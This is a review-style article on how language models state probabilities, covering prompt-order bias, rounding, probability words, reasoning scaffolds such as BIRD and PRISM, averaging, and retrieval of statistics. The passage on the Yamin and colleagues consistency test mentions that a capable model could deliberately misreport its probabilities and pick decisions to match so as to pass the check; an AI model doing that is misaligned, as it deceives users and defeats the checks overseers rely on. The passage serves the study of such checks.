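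Most of the tuned models correctly put nearly all their probability on the two colors, but none divided it well between them. A fixed rule that gave 70% to the larger pile was closer to the right probabilities than any model. On similar questions, such as which kind of tree lightning had struck, no model did better than a rule that gave 100% to the larger group.

The errors depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini gave purple most of the probability for all 100 pairs of numbers, whichever pile was larger. When white came first, it tended to favor the larger pile. Llama 3.1 8B often preferred the color named second.

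Averaging over both orders, as Cruz and colleagues did, cancels a preference for one position, but it can't recover information that the model never used. For example, if a bag holds 17 red and 99 blue marbles, a model that always picks the first color gives blue 100% in one order and 0% in the other. The average is 50%, but the right answer is 85%.

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results describe older models. In Potash's 2026 tests, recent models' odds were off by only about 9% when the prompt stated every probability as a number. Those tests used written answers, so they don't show whether newer models' token probabilities still depend on word order.

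### Familiar numbers, ties and rounding

Models use surprisingly few different numbers when they write probabilities. *TRIAGE* shows this for the same intensive-care patients, with reasoning switched off:

| Model and readout | Share of patients given the most common value | Share given one of the seven most common values | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, written | 37.0% | 75.3% | 55 |
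| gpt-oss-120b, token probability | 2.3% | 10.5% | 1,375 |
| Qwen3-14B, written | 32.9% | 86.5% | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B, token probability | 2.3% | 14.0% | 137 |

Models probably pick up their preference for round numbers from text, because people like round numbers too. Lovering and colleagues cite a count showing that numbers ending in 5 were more common than numbers ending in 7 in one large training dataset. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of 5.

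Patients with the same number can't be ranked against each other. gpt-oss-120b gives its most common value to 37% of patients, so that value alone ties about 14% of all pairs (0.37 × 0.37). These ties may still lower the AUC only slightly, because a tie counts as half a correct pair and many of the tied patients would have been hard to tell apart anyway.

Rounding can distort the probabilities more than the ranking. Suppose a model has the right rates for the four equally large groups in the earlier example (2%, 5%, 10% and 20%), but writes only multiples of 5 and gives the first group 5%. The first two groups are then tied, which lowers the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, but the first group's estimate is two and a half times its true rate.

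Whole-number percentages work worst for rare outcomes. If 1 in 1,000 people get a disease each year, an answer of 1% is ten times too high, and an answer of 0% means there is no risk. A model that writes 1% for everyone with a low risk also fails to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.4%.

Some prompts limit how precisely a model can state a probability. In the format that Cruz and colleagues used, a model that writes one digit per token can only answer in whole percentages. Asking for cases per 100,000 people would let the model state risks below 1%, though it would still need to have learned the right rate.

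### Framing and the number of estimates

Jhang's October 2026 study tested how the wording of new information changes a written probability. Each question described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. The model then saw an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

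The study covered 15 combinations of model and settings, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang measured how far each extra sentence moved the probability in the expected direction. If the probability is 70% after a supporting sentence and 30% after a weakening one, the average movement is 20 points, whatever the starting probability was.

When the prompt introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned", the average movement was 16 to 29 points in all 15 cases. With "Someone said that", it was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of them. Giving less weight to hearsay is reasonable, but that alone would not explain why the second wording also made more answers move in the wrong direction in the original setups and the first group that Jhang added.

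Jhang also compared asking for one probability with asking for five, each with a weight, and averaging them. Averaging lowered the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) in all 15 cases, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most cases it also reduced the effect of the extra sentence, by up to 13.7 points.

The questions have no known true probabilities, so the study can't show whether the less extreme answers were more accurate. Less extreme answers might help when a model gives 99% on little evidence. But for a disease that affects 1% of people, the model should answer below 5%, and a higher answer would be a worse estimate.

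### Probability words

Many answers contain no number, only a word such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 such expressions stands for. The researchers compared the answers with averages from an older review of 20 studies of people.

On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers also agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were higher for the other expressions. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. People disagree widely about that word. The upward shift may be slightly larger for negative words such as "improbable", but the evidence for this is weak.

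Stating a probability in words can mislead a reader even if the model has the right probability. If a model calls a 25% risk of side effects "unlikely" and a patient takes that to mean 15%, the patient will underestimate the risk.

"Too high" here means higher than people's usual reading, which isn't perfectly consistent either. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%, but they add up to 85% in the human averages and about 96% in the models' answers.

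Asking the models to explain their answers usually made repeated answers more alike, but it did not remove the upward shift. It also produced some strange mistakes. In one case, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, missed by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than always answering 50, which would miss by about 25.

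In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how well language models put numerical probabilities into words. Nine models received 100 simulated estimates of the probability of one event, such as a flood or a drug reaction, and chose one of seven expressions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices differed from the midpoints of expert ranges by an average of 8 percentage points. The other models, most of them small (4 to 8 billion parameters), were off by 24 to 41 points.

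All nine models tended to choose words that overstated the probability, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. Their choices did not improve when the prompt stated the exact probability, so the difficulty was in matching a word to a number, not in working out the number from a list.

The two studies seem to contradict each other. A model that reads "unlikely" as a higher number than people do should choose weaker words than people would for the same number, but the models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested chose stronger ones. This may be because the studies used different models and prompts. A model may also translate words into numbers differently from how it translates numbers into words, as the large round-trip errors of the small models suggest. Asking for a number avoids the translation.

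### Information missing from the stated number

A model that states an inaccurate probability may still have better information about the risk. For example, it might distinguish between patients when it makes a decision but give them all the same rounded probability.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test for this. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. If the stated probability contains all the relevant information the model has, the decision should add nothing to it:

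P(ill | stated probability, decision) = P(ill | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 of the 100. If the stated probability includes all the information in the diagnoses, about 30% of each group should be ill, which is 12 of the 40 diagnosed patients and 18 of the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the other 60, the diagnoses contain information that is missing from the stated probability.

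The test doesn't depend on how a model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. A model that gives more weight to missed diagnoses may diagnose more of the 100 patients, but if it has no information beyond the 30%, it can't identify which ones are ill.

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and simulated cases of fever and infant colic based on probability models built by a pediatric expert. For each condition, they asked about 200 cases, five times each.

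All 16 combinations of model and condition failed. To see how much information was missing from the stated probability, the researchers predicted who was ill from that probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error. Negative values mean it made the predictions slightly worse.

| Condition | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
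|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The average loss was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Their decisions added almost nothing to the loss for diabetes, but the loss for heart disease was considerable even for these models. The averages are imprecise, with a 95% interval of −5% to 15% for DeepSeek-R1.

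The stated probabilities were still sensibly related to the decisions. As the probability rises, a model should move toward actions that make more sense for an ill patient. The results were compatible with this in 15 of the 16 combinations, the exception being Llama 4 Scout on fever.

Random variation could produce a failure even if the model has no better probability than the one it reports. When the researchers repeated the same question, GPT-5's answers for a patient varied with a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 percentage points. If the number and the decision are both noisy summaries of the same evidence, each will contain information that the other lacks. Rounding has a similar effect because it gives patients with somewhat different risks the same number.

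The researchers also told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, which rewards an honest probability. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the numbers about as much as repeating the question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by about 22 points, compared with about 10 when the question was repeated.

All 16 combinations still failed after the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to fit the observed outcomes. An adjustment that depends only on the stated probability gives the same result for everyone assigned the same probability, so it can't restore distinctions missing from the original probabilities.

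Passing the test would not prove that a model reports everything it has learned. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model could misreport its probabilities on purpose and choose decisions to match. The test also doesn't measure accuracy. A model could state a 40% risk of diabetes for the woman with fatigue, make decisions that fit that number, and pass, even though the number is about three times too high.

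## Whether structured reasoning improves the estimates

A model may have learned more about a risk than its stated probability reflects. A reasoning scaffold is a procedure meant to draw out that knowledge before the model answers. It can be an instruction to think step by step, or a method that splits one question into dozens and combines the answers with a formula. A scaffold that supplies no outside facts can only reorganize what the model has already learned, so whether it helps depends on the kind of error.

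| Error | What a scaffold could do about it |
|---|---|
| Wrong base rate | Derive the rate from related facts that the model has learned better |
| Wrong effect sizes | Ask about each factor several times, in different contexts, and average |
| Wrong combination | Leave the arithmetic to a formula outside the model |
| Noisy or rounded answers | Average many answers |

Base rates are hard to correct with structured reasoning, because the model's estimates of related quantities have to be more accurate than its estimate of the rate itself. *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (Xia, Lu and Eisner, 2024) gives the example of how many people in Nigeria own laptops. A model's direct estimate might be rough, but its estimates of what Nigerians do for a living might be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of adults work in offices, and that 60% of office workers and 8% of other adults own a laptop.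 The overall share is then 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.08, or about 13%. But if the model's guesses about occupations are no better than its guess about laptops, this calculation won't improve the estimate.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning helps most obviously with arithmetic, though large models may not need the help. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) gave six models tables of invented counts and asked for conditional probabilities, such as how often Y was C when X was A. It measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a yes-or-no question, this is the gap between the model's probability and the correct one.

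With 54 combinations in the table, GPT-4.1 mini had an average error of 0.016, and with 36 or fewer it had almost none. Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.198 on the largest table. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason had an error of 0.100, compared with 0.177 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The larger models struggled when the prompt listed every observation instead of the counts. Letting GPT-4.1 mini write code to count them solved most of that problem.

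When the model has to supply real-world probabilities itself, more reasoning has made little difference. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities were equally accurate whether or not the model explained its reasoning first. Renda and colleagues likewise found that reasoning effort mattered little in OpenEstimate.

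Reasoning first also had little effect on ordering in *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). People compared pairs of conditions that favored the same outcome and judged which favored it more, or whether the two were equal. The models gave a probability for each condition separately, and the test measured how often those probabilities matched the people's judgment. Random guessing scores 0.333. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.303 when it stated a probability directly and 0.309 when it reasoned first, while Llama 2 70B fell from 0.311 to 0.294.

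The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In *TRIAGE*, reasoning pushed token probabilities toward 0 or 1, partly because the models tended to cite evidence for only one outcome. The researchers therefore added a sentence that told the models to weigh the evidence for both survival and death. They estimated the risk as the share of 10 sampled answers that predicted death.

| Model and prompt | AUC | ECE |
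|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 0.760 | 0.236 |
| gpt-oss-120b, both sides | 0.755 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 0.693 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-14B, both sides | 0.708 | 0.575 |

Structured reasoning improved calibration slightly and left the ranking of risks about the same, but the probabilities were still very inaccurate. The full TRIAGE method calibrates much better, but it trains the model on patients whose outcomes are known.

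*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that suggests why explanations help so little. A model was asked for the stroke risk of a 79-year-old woman. Its output listed high blood pressure as a major risk factor, the absence of heart disease as lowering the risk, and former smoking as adding some. It then rated the risk as moderate and gave 0.5 as the answer. The explanation included the direction of each factor's effect but no base rate or effect sizes, so it provided no basis for choosing 0.5 over 0.05.

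These comparisons cover models from before 2026. Newer models may make better use of long reasoning, but they would still need to have learned the right rates.

### BIRD: combining coarse judgments

A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows, with a probability table for each variable. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer, for instance, means that the table for lung cancer has one row for smokers and another for nonsmokers. BIRD builds a simple network of this kind for a choice between two outcomes, such as whether or not to put a charging station at a certain site:

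1. The model writes 10 sentences for each outcome about situations that would make it more likely, then condenses them into factors with a few possible values each.
2. The model judges which outcome each value supports. A program drops the factors that make no difference.
3. The program draws 128 random combinations that include a value for every factor. The model rates each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the program converts the ratings into fixed numbers from 0% to 100%.
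4. The program finds the probability p for each factor value that best reproduces those ratings.
5. For a new case, the model decides which values the description implies. The program averages over the possible values of any factor that the description leaves out.

The formula that combines the factors is

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ))

Two factors that each give 75% therefore combine to 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90%. This is the same as starting from a base rate of 50%, which Feng and colleagues assume for every question, and adding each factor's log-odds. Each factor has an odds ratio of 3, which takes 50% to 75%. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds by the same two ratios raised a 5% base rate to only 32%.

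The fitting in step 4 can partly make up for a wrong base rate by lowering the p's. But it also adds a penalty when a value that supports an outcome leaves that outcome's average probability below 50%. The penalty is reasonable for a choice between two options but not for predicting strokes, because most people with high blood pressure don't have a stroke in a given year, even though it raises their risk.

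BIRD improved the ordering in the test with pairs of conditions. With Llama 3.1, it scored 0.588 on 350 pairs, nearly twice as high as the same model's direct answers. Some of this gain came from information that the model already had but did not express in separate numbers, since Llama 3.1 scored 0.511 when it saw both conditions together and only had to pick one.

Most of the gain also did not depend on the fitted effect sizes. BIRD still scored 0.568 with every supporting value set to 75% and every opposing value set to 25%, without any fitting. Counting the share of factors that favored the outcome scored 0.532. This fits Dawes's results, in which crude weights with the right signs ranked cases well.

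Feng and colleagues also had BIRD choose the likelier outcome in three datasets about common sense, planning and the order of events. With Llama 3.1, BIRD was right 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more often than a majority vote among step-by-step answers. With Llama 2, its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the vote's on one dataset and 2.8 and 4.8 points lower on the other two. BIRD needs no labeled outcomes, but none of these tests compared its probabilities with recorded frequencies.

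### Variable-by-variable reasoning

Xia and colleagues compared their method's estimates with recorded frequencies. For a question about the price of an Airbnb in Newark, the model first lists up to four relevant variables, such as price, rating, number of beds and location, and chooses which pairs are related. Then, in separate prompts, it estimates how common each value is, and how common the values of one variable are given another, such as how common each price is among listings with two beds. It also answers the original question directly.

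These estimates usually contradict each other. In an invented example, the model estimates that 40% of listings have at least two beds, and that 60% of those listings and 20% of the others cost over $150. These numbers imply that 36% of all listings cost over $150 (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2), but the model estimates 50%.

To reconcile them, a program looks for one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. It minimizes

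Σ w(bᵢ − qᵢ)² − H

Here bᵢ is one of the model's estimates, qᵢ is the joint distribution's value for the same quantity, and w is the weight on agreement. H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more even, so the program avoids patterns that the estimates do not require. In the example, the share of listings over $150 would end up between 36% and 50%. If the real share is 30%, the result is consistent but still too high.

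The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o mini on three datasets. The baseline averaged the model's direct step-by-step answers, using about as many prompts as the method needed to collect its estimates. The table shows the average total variation distance from the recorded distribution, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Average of direct answers | Variable by variable |
|---|---|---|
| American Time Use Survey | 0.094 | 0.099 |
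| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |

The method made practically no difference. It used no recorded answers for the test questions, though the researchers had tuned their prompts and the weight w on other parts of the first two datasets.

Two further experiments help explain the result. Replacing some of the model's chosen variables with random ones had no significant effect, so the model's choice of variables added little. Replacing its numerical estimates with recorded values reduced the error to zero, partly because those estimates often included the answer to the original question. Xia and colleagues suspect that their questions were too easy, since the method can help only when a model can estimate the parts of a problem more accurately than the answer. That is plausible, but they don't show that many questions meet this condition.

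### PRISM: rebuilding an estimate from comparisons

PRISM, the method that Nan and colleagues published in January 2026, relies on models being better at comparing two cases than at stating a single probability. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the things that contributed to it. To find a factor's Shapley value, add the factors one at a time in every possible order and average the change that occurs when this factor joins:

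φᵢ = (1/m!) Σ [f(earlier factors and i) − f(earlier factors)]

The sum runs over all m! orders of the m factors, and f is the log-odds of the model's answer. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million orders, so the researchers sample 10 orders for each factor. For each one, the model estimates the risk with and without the factor in the same prompt. The final probability is

p = σ(φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ)

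where φ₀ is the base log-odds and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

A model may overestimate a disease risk just because some facts are marked "unknown". For data in tables, the researchers therefore fill the gaps with a typical reference person's values. A Shapley value then measures how much a fact contributes to the difference between the model's estimate and its estimate for that reference person.

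Here is a small calculation with invented numbers. The reference person doesn't smoke and has normal blood pressure.

| Person | Model's stroke probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person | 10% | −2.20 |
| High blood pressure only | 25% | −1.10 |
| Smoker only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both | 50% | 0 |

High blood pressure adds 1.10 if it comes first and 1.39 if it comes after smoking, so its Shapley value is 1.24. Smoking adds 0.81 or 1.10, so its value is 0.95. Together they add 2.20 before rounding. The last step is to add the base:

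| Base probability for the reference person | Final probability for someone with both factors |
|---|---|
| 10% (the model's answer) | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

With the model's own base, the calculation returns the model's direct answer of 50%. If the reference person's true risk is 1% and the model overstates everyone's log-odds by the same amount, that error cancels in every comparison and the Shapley values are correct. But when the researchers add the model's base, the estimate contains the full error again. Exaggerated effects don't cancel. If the model doubles every difference in log-odds, the Shapley values also double.

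The choice of base matters just as much in the published examples. For an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure and heart disease, the Shapley values add up to 4.24. Nan and colleagues use a base of 1% for this example and get a stroke probability of 41%. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's average answer for the reference person is 0.1%, and using that as the base would make her probability about 6.5%. The patients rank in the same order with either base.

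From each of four datasets, Nan and colleagues tested the ordering on 300 people, half of whom had the outcome. PRISM used no labeled cases. The table shows the AUC.

| Outcome and model | One direct answer | Average of 10 answers | BIRD | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.851 |
| Heart disease, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Stroke, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
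| Loan default, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.655 |
| High income, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.876 |
| Heart disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.844 |
| Stroke, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.803 | 0.826 |
| Loan default, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.654 |

PRISM beat the average of 10 answers in seven of the eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The standard errors of its AUCs are 0.02 to 0.03, and only the gain for loan default with Gemini is large compared with them. BIRD had succeeded with pairs of everyday conditions, but here, in a version that Nan and colleagues adapted for numerical data, it ranked people less well than a single direct answer in six of the eight comparisons.

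PRISM also did not improve the AUC when the models predicted from doctors' notes which of 200 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.630 with PRISM and 0.641 with the average of five direct answers. Gemini reached 0.659 and 0.672.

The evidence on PRISM's calibration is weaker. Nan and colleagues plot predicted against observed rates, weighting the cases so that each outcome is as common as in the full dataset. PRISM's curves are generally closer to the ideal line than those of the other methods, but the paper reports no ECE values. It also says that good calibration requires a suitable base. Someone who knows the reference person's true risk can supply one, but that knowledge comes from outside the model.

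PRISM's main advantage is that it shows the base rate in one place, where a user can replace it. But it is slow, taking about 93 seconds to produce a single stroke estimate with GPT-4.1 mini.

### Filling in a network's tables

Nafar and colleagues start with a Bayesian network whose variables and arrows are already set, and use the language model only to fill in the probabilities. For a network with an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, they ask how likely a smoker is to have lung cancer, and then how likely a smoker is not to have it. If the model answers 30% and 90%, they divide both by their sum, 120%, to get 25% and 75%. They repeat this for every row of the network's probability tables. Standard software can then calculate other probabilities from the completed network, which prevents errors in combining the estimates as long as the arrows are right.

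They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 80 published networks from fields such as medicine and engineering. The method itself used no labeled data. To measure the error, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where p is the network's original probability and q is the model's estimate. The models did better than a uniform baseline that gives every possible value the same probability. But this is a low bar for rare outcomes. If the true rate is 2% and the model says 10%, the KL divergence is 0.05, while the uniform answer of 50% scores 0.60. An estimate five times too high therefore looks nearly twelve times better than the baseline.

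A more informative comparison is with estimates based only on data, which needed at least 30 cases drawn from a network to match the median error of the models' estimates. The same 30 cases have to fill every table in the network, so many rows would have few cases or none. The result therefore does not mean that each of the models' probabilities was as good as an estimate from 30 observations.

Asking about each value separately worked better than asking for a whole row at once. Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, perhaps because they are often extreme, and the KL divergence becomes very large when the estimated probability of something that does happen is close to zero.

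Some of the original tables came from recorded data, but others came from experts or were artificial. The study therefore tests whether the models' estimates match published networks, which do not always match real frequencies. The models may also have read some of the papers that describe the networks. Still, combining the models' estimates with small samples gave better results than either source alone.

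### Averaging answers

Averaging removes scatter but not shared bias. If a model's answers to a question are off by b on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of s, the mean squared error of an average of n independent answers is

b² + s²/n

In tests by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5's repeated answers varied by about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model with that much scatter is also 15 points too high on average. Averaging its answers would reduce the scatter but not the bias. Its typical error, the square root of (bias² + scatter² / number of answers), would be 18.0 points for one answer, 15.3 for an average of ten and 15.0 for an average of a million. Without the bias, averaging ten answers would cut the typical error from 10 points to 3.2.

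Averaging several answers can improve the ordering even when the bias remains, because scatter sometimes puts two people in the wrong order and rounding often gives them the same number. When Nan and colleagues averaged ten answers instead of using one, GPT-4.1 mini's AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.024, while the change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUC ranged from −0.008 to +0.009. Nafar and colleagues found no real benefit from taking up to five answers per question, but they had set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so there was little scatter to remove.

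Averaging the estimates of several different models can also reduce bias if some are too high where others are too low. But models trained on similar text are likely to share many of their errors. In OpenEstimate, for example, all the model families tended to overestimate, so their average would also tend to be too high.

Weighted averages can do better if the weights come from real data. *Bayesian prompt ensembles* combines a model's answers to several versions of a prompt and reports better calibration in text classification, but it needs a small set of labeled examples to set the weights. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) has a language model write many statistical models of the same problem, fits each to observed data and takes a weighted average of the results. Lorenz and Fritz also included real success rates in the prompts for the panels of models they tested. All three use data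 from outside the model, so their results are not evidence that averaging alone corrects a shared bias.

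## Whether retrieved data improves the estimates

A model that has never learned how common diabetes is can't work out the rate by reasoning, but it can look the rate up, or someone can put it in the prompt. Both count as retrieval here. Retrieved data can improve an estimate only if the source covers the right population and year, the model or a person finds the rate for people like the one in the question, and the model uses that rate in its answer. How much of this work the model does itself depends on the kind of retrieval.

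| Kind of help | Finding a source | Matching population and year | Getting the right conditional rate | Using it in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web search | Model | Model | Possible only if someone has published it | Model |
| Statistics for similar groups, in the prompt | Person who writes the prompt | Mostly that person | Model adjusts the supplied rates | Model |
| Raw data with tools | Model downloads it | Model selects the records | Model calculates it | Model |
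| Validated risk calculator | Model or developer picks the calculator | Depends on which patients the formula came from | Formula | Model passes on the result |

### Finding a published figure

Chatbots often make mistakes when copying official figures. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for a table of the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook* of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They entered the prompt 10 times in one conversation, once in each of 10 separate conversations, and 5 times in a conversation where they had loaded the publication itself. ChatGPT's answers were 34% correct in the single conversation, 17% in the separate ones and 14% with the publication loaded, according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026).

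The percentages are probably shares of individual figures, of which a full table has 56, since 14% of five tables is not a whole number. Having the right document did not help in this test. But five prompts are a small sample, and they were all given in one conversation, so an early mistake could have affected later answers.

Tebrake and colleagues' remedy is to stop the language model from writing the number. Their system, also called StatGPT, has the model turn the user's request into a structured query to an official database, which returns the published figure. This prevents copying errors, but a badly chosen query would still return an exact figure for the wrong year or population.

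The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a smaller test from June 2025, in which testers asked several chatbots and search tools for the UK's economic growth in each quarter of 1973. Microsoft's Copilot was wrong the first time and right when the testers repeated the prompt. Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter, though the official figure was 4.9% and the correct page was at the top of Google's results. Claude found the right sources but didn't answer.

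ChatGPT was right about the last two quarters and slightly wrong about the first two, giving 5.0% and 0.1% instead of 4.9% and 0.2%. The UK's statistics office had revised its figures for exactly those two quarters after 2018, and its website still had pages with different numbers. ChatGPT may have copied outdated official figures.

An outdated statistic looks like a current one unless the page carries a warning, and models can miss even clear warnings. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that discontinued or replaced statistics may circulate in the same way, though the study did not test that.

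Search tools also change quickly. Jaan Nellis, who co-wrote the Market Research Society's report, says Google's chatbot and search agent gave different answers in the summer but agreed by September (Research Live, *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*).

### The web-search test

Plečko and colleagues tested whether web search improves estimates for population groups. From the 63 tasks they had given GPT-4.1, they picked 11 on which it had scored zero and reran them, letting the model search the web for every question. It again scored zero on all 11.

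The result covers only three topics, since eight of the 11 tasks are about marijuana use, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. The test used one model from 2025 and left out the other 52 tasks, where search could have improved or worsened the estimates.

The scoring could also hide a large improvement, because it turns every negative result into zero. Suppose 90% of people in every group have health insurance. The baseline estimate of 100% for every group is off by 10 points, so a model's average error must be below 10 points to score above zero. If search cut the model's average error from 30 points to 11, its score would be zero both with and without search.

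However, the choice of tasks made it easy for search to appear to help. Scores that start at zero can only stay there or rise, so even random changes in the answers could have produced an apparent gain. A model could also score above zero without finding a rate for each group. Giving every group the population average would have scored 46 on average over the 63 tasks, so a model that found the national rate and repeated it for every group would probably have scored above zero on most of the 11 tasks.

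Plečko and colleagues report the scores but not what the model searched for or found, so the step that failed is unknown. The search may have found nothing useful, since few web pages are likely to give marijuana use by education, race and sex together. It may have found a rate for the wrong population. The drug-use survey includes teenagers, for example, so a published rate for adults would not match it. Or the model may have found a good figure and not used it.

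### A correct figure for the wrong group

The diabetes statistics from Gwira, Fryar and Gu show how a search can return only correct figures and still mislead. Take a 35-year-old with obesity and a 65-year-old of normal weight. Their report gives rates by weight and rates by age:

| Person | Rate for the weight group | Rate for the age group |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, with obesity | 24.2% | 3.6% |
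| Aged 65, normal weight | 6.8% | 27.3% |

If the search returns rates by weight, the younger person appears to have more than three times the older person's risk. If it returns rates by age, the older person appears to have more than seven times the younger person's risk. A model that used whichever figure came up first could get the order wrong, even if it would have ranked the two correctly from memory.

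Answering the question requires the rate for age and weight together. Without it, the model has to combine the separate figures for each. Adding both changes in log-odds to the national rate, as in the earlier example of the woman with fatigue, gives about 6% for the younger person and 13% for the older one. These estimates are rough, but much better than those from either column alone.

The mismatch can also be in the definition. For the woman with fatigue, a search might return 17.7%, the correct rate of diabetes at ages 40 to 59. That is nearly three times the rate among people her age who haven't been diagnosed with diabetes.

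Models can misapply figures even when the prompt supplies them. Lorenz and Fritz had panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimate how much AI would increase the damage from ransomware. Each panel consisted of five copies of one model, each with a different expert role. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of more than $550,000. One question was meant to be about the size of the payment among victims who pay. Four of the five panelists in each panel started instead from the average over all victims, 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

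The question could be read either way. When Lorenz and Fritz asked explicitly for the amount among victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the experts' median at every level of AI capability. Claude's estimates were close to that median at the lowest level and rose to 1.7 times it at the highest. The experts' median is itself an estimate, not a recorded outcome, so this shows only that the panels were now answering the same question as the experts.

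### Rates for similar cases

Retrieval is most likely to improve an estimate when the prompt contains known rates for very similar cases. Lorenz and Fritz used such prompts to forecast AI systems' success rates in cybersecurity tests. For two of the three benchmarks, the prompt gave the overall success rates of all the other AI systems (19 on Cybench, 22 on CyberGym) along with descriptions, and the panel had to estimate the missing rate. For BountyBench, it gave a table of success rates for 10 systems on 3 types of task, with one cell left blank.

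The table shows the average error in percentage points. The first row gives the error from averaging the supplied rates and ignoring everything else.

| Estimate | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other systems' rates | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
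| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

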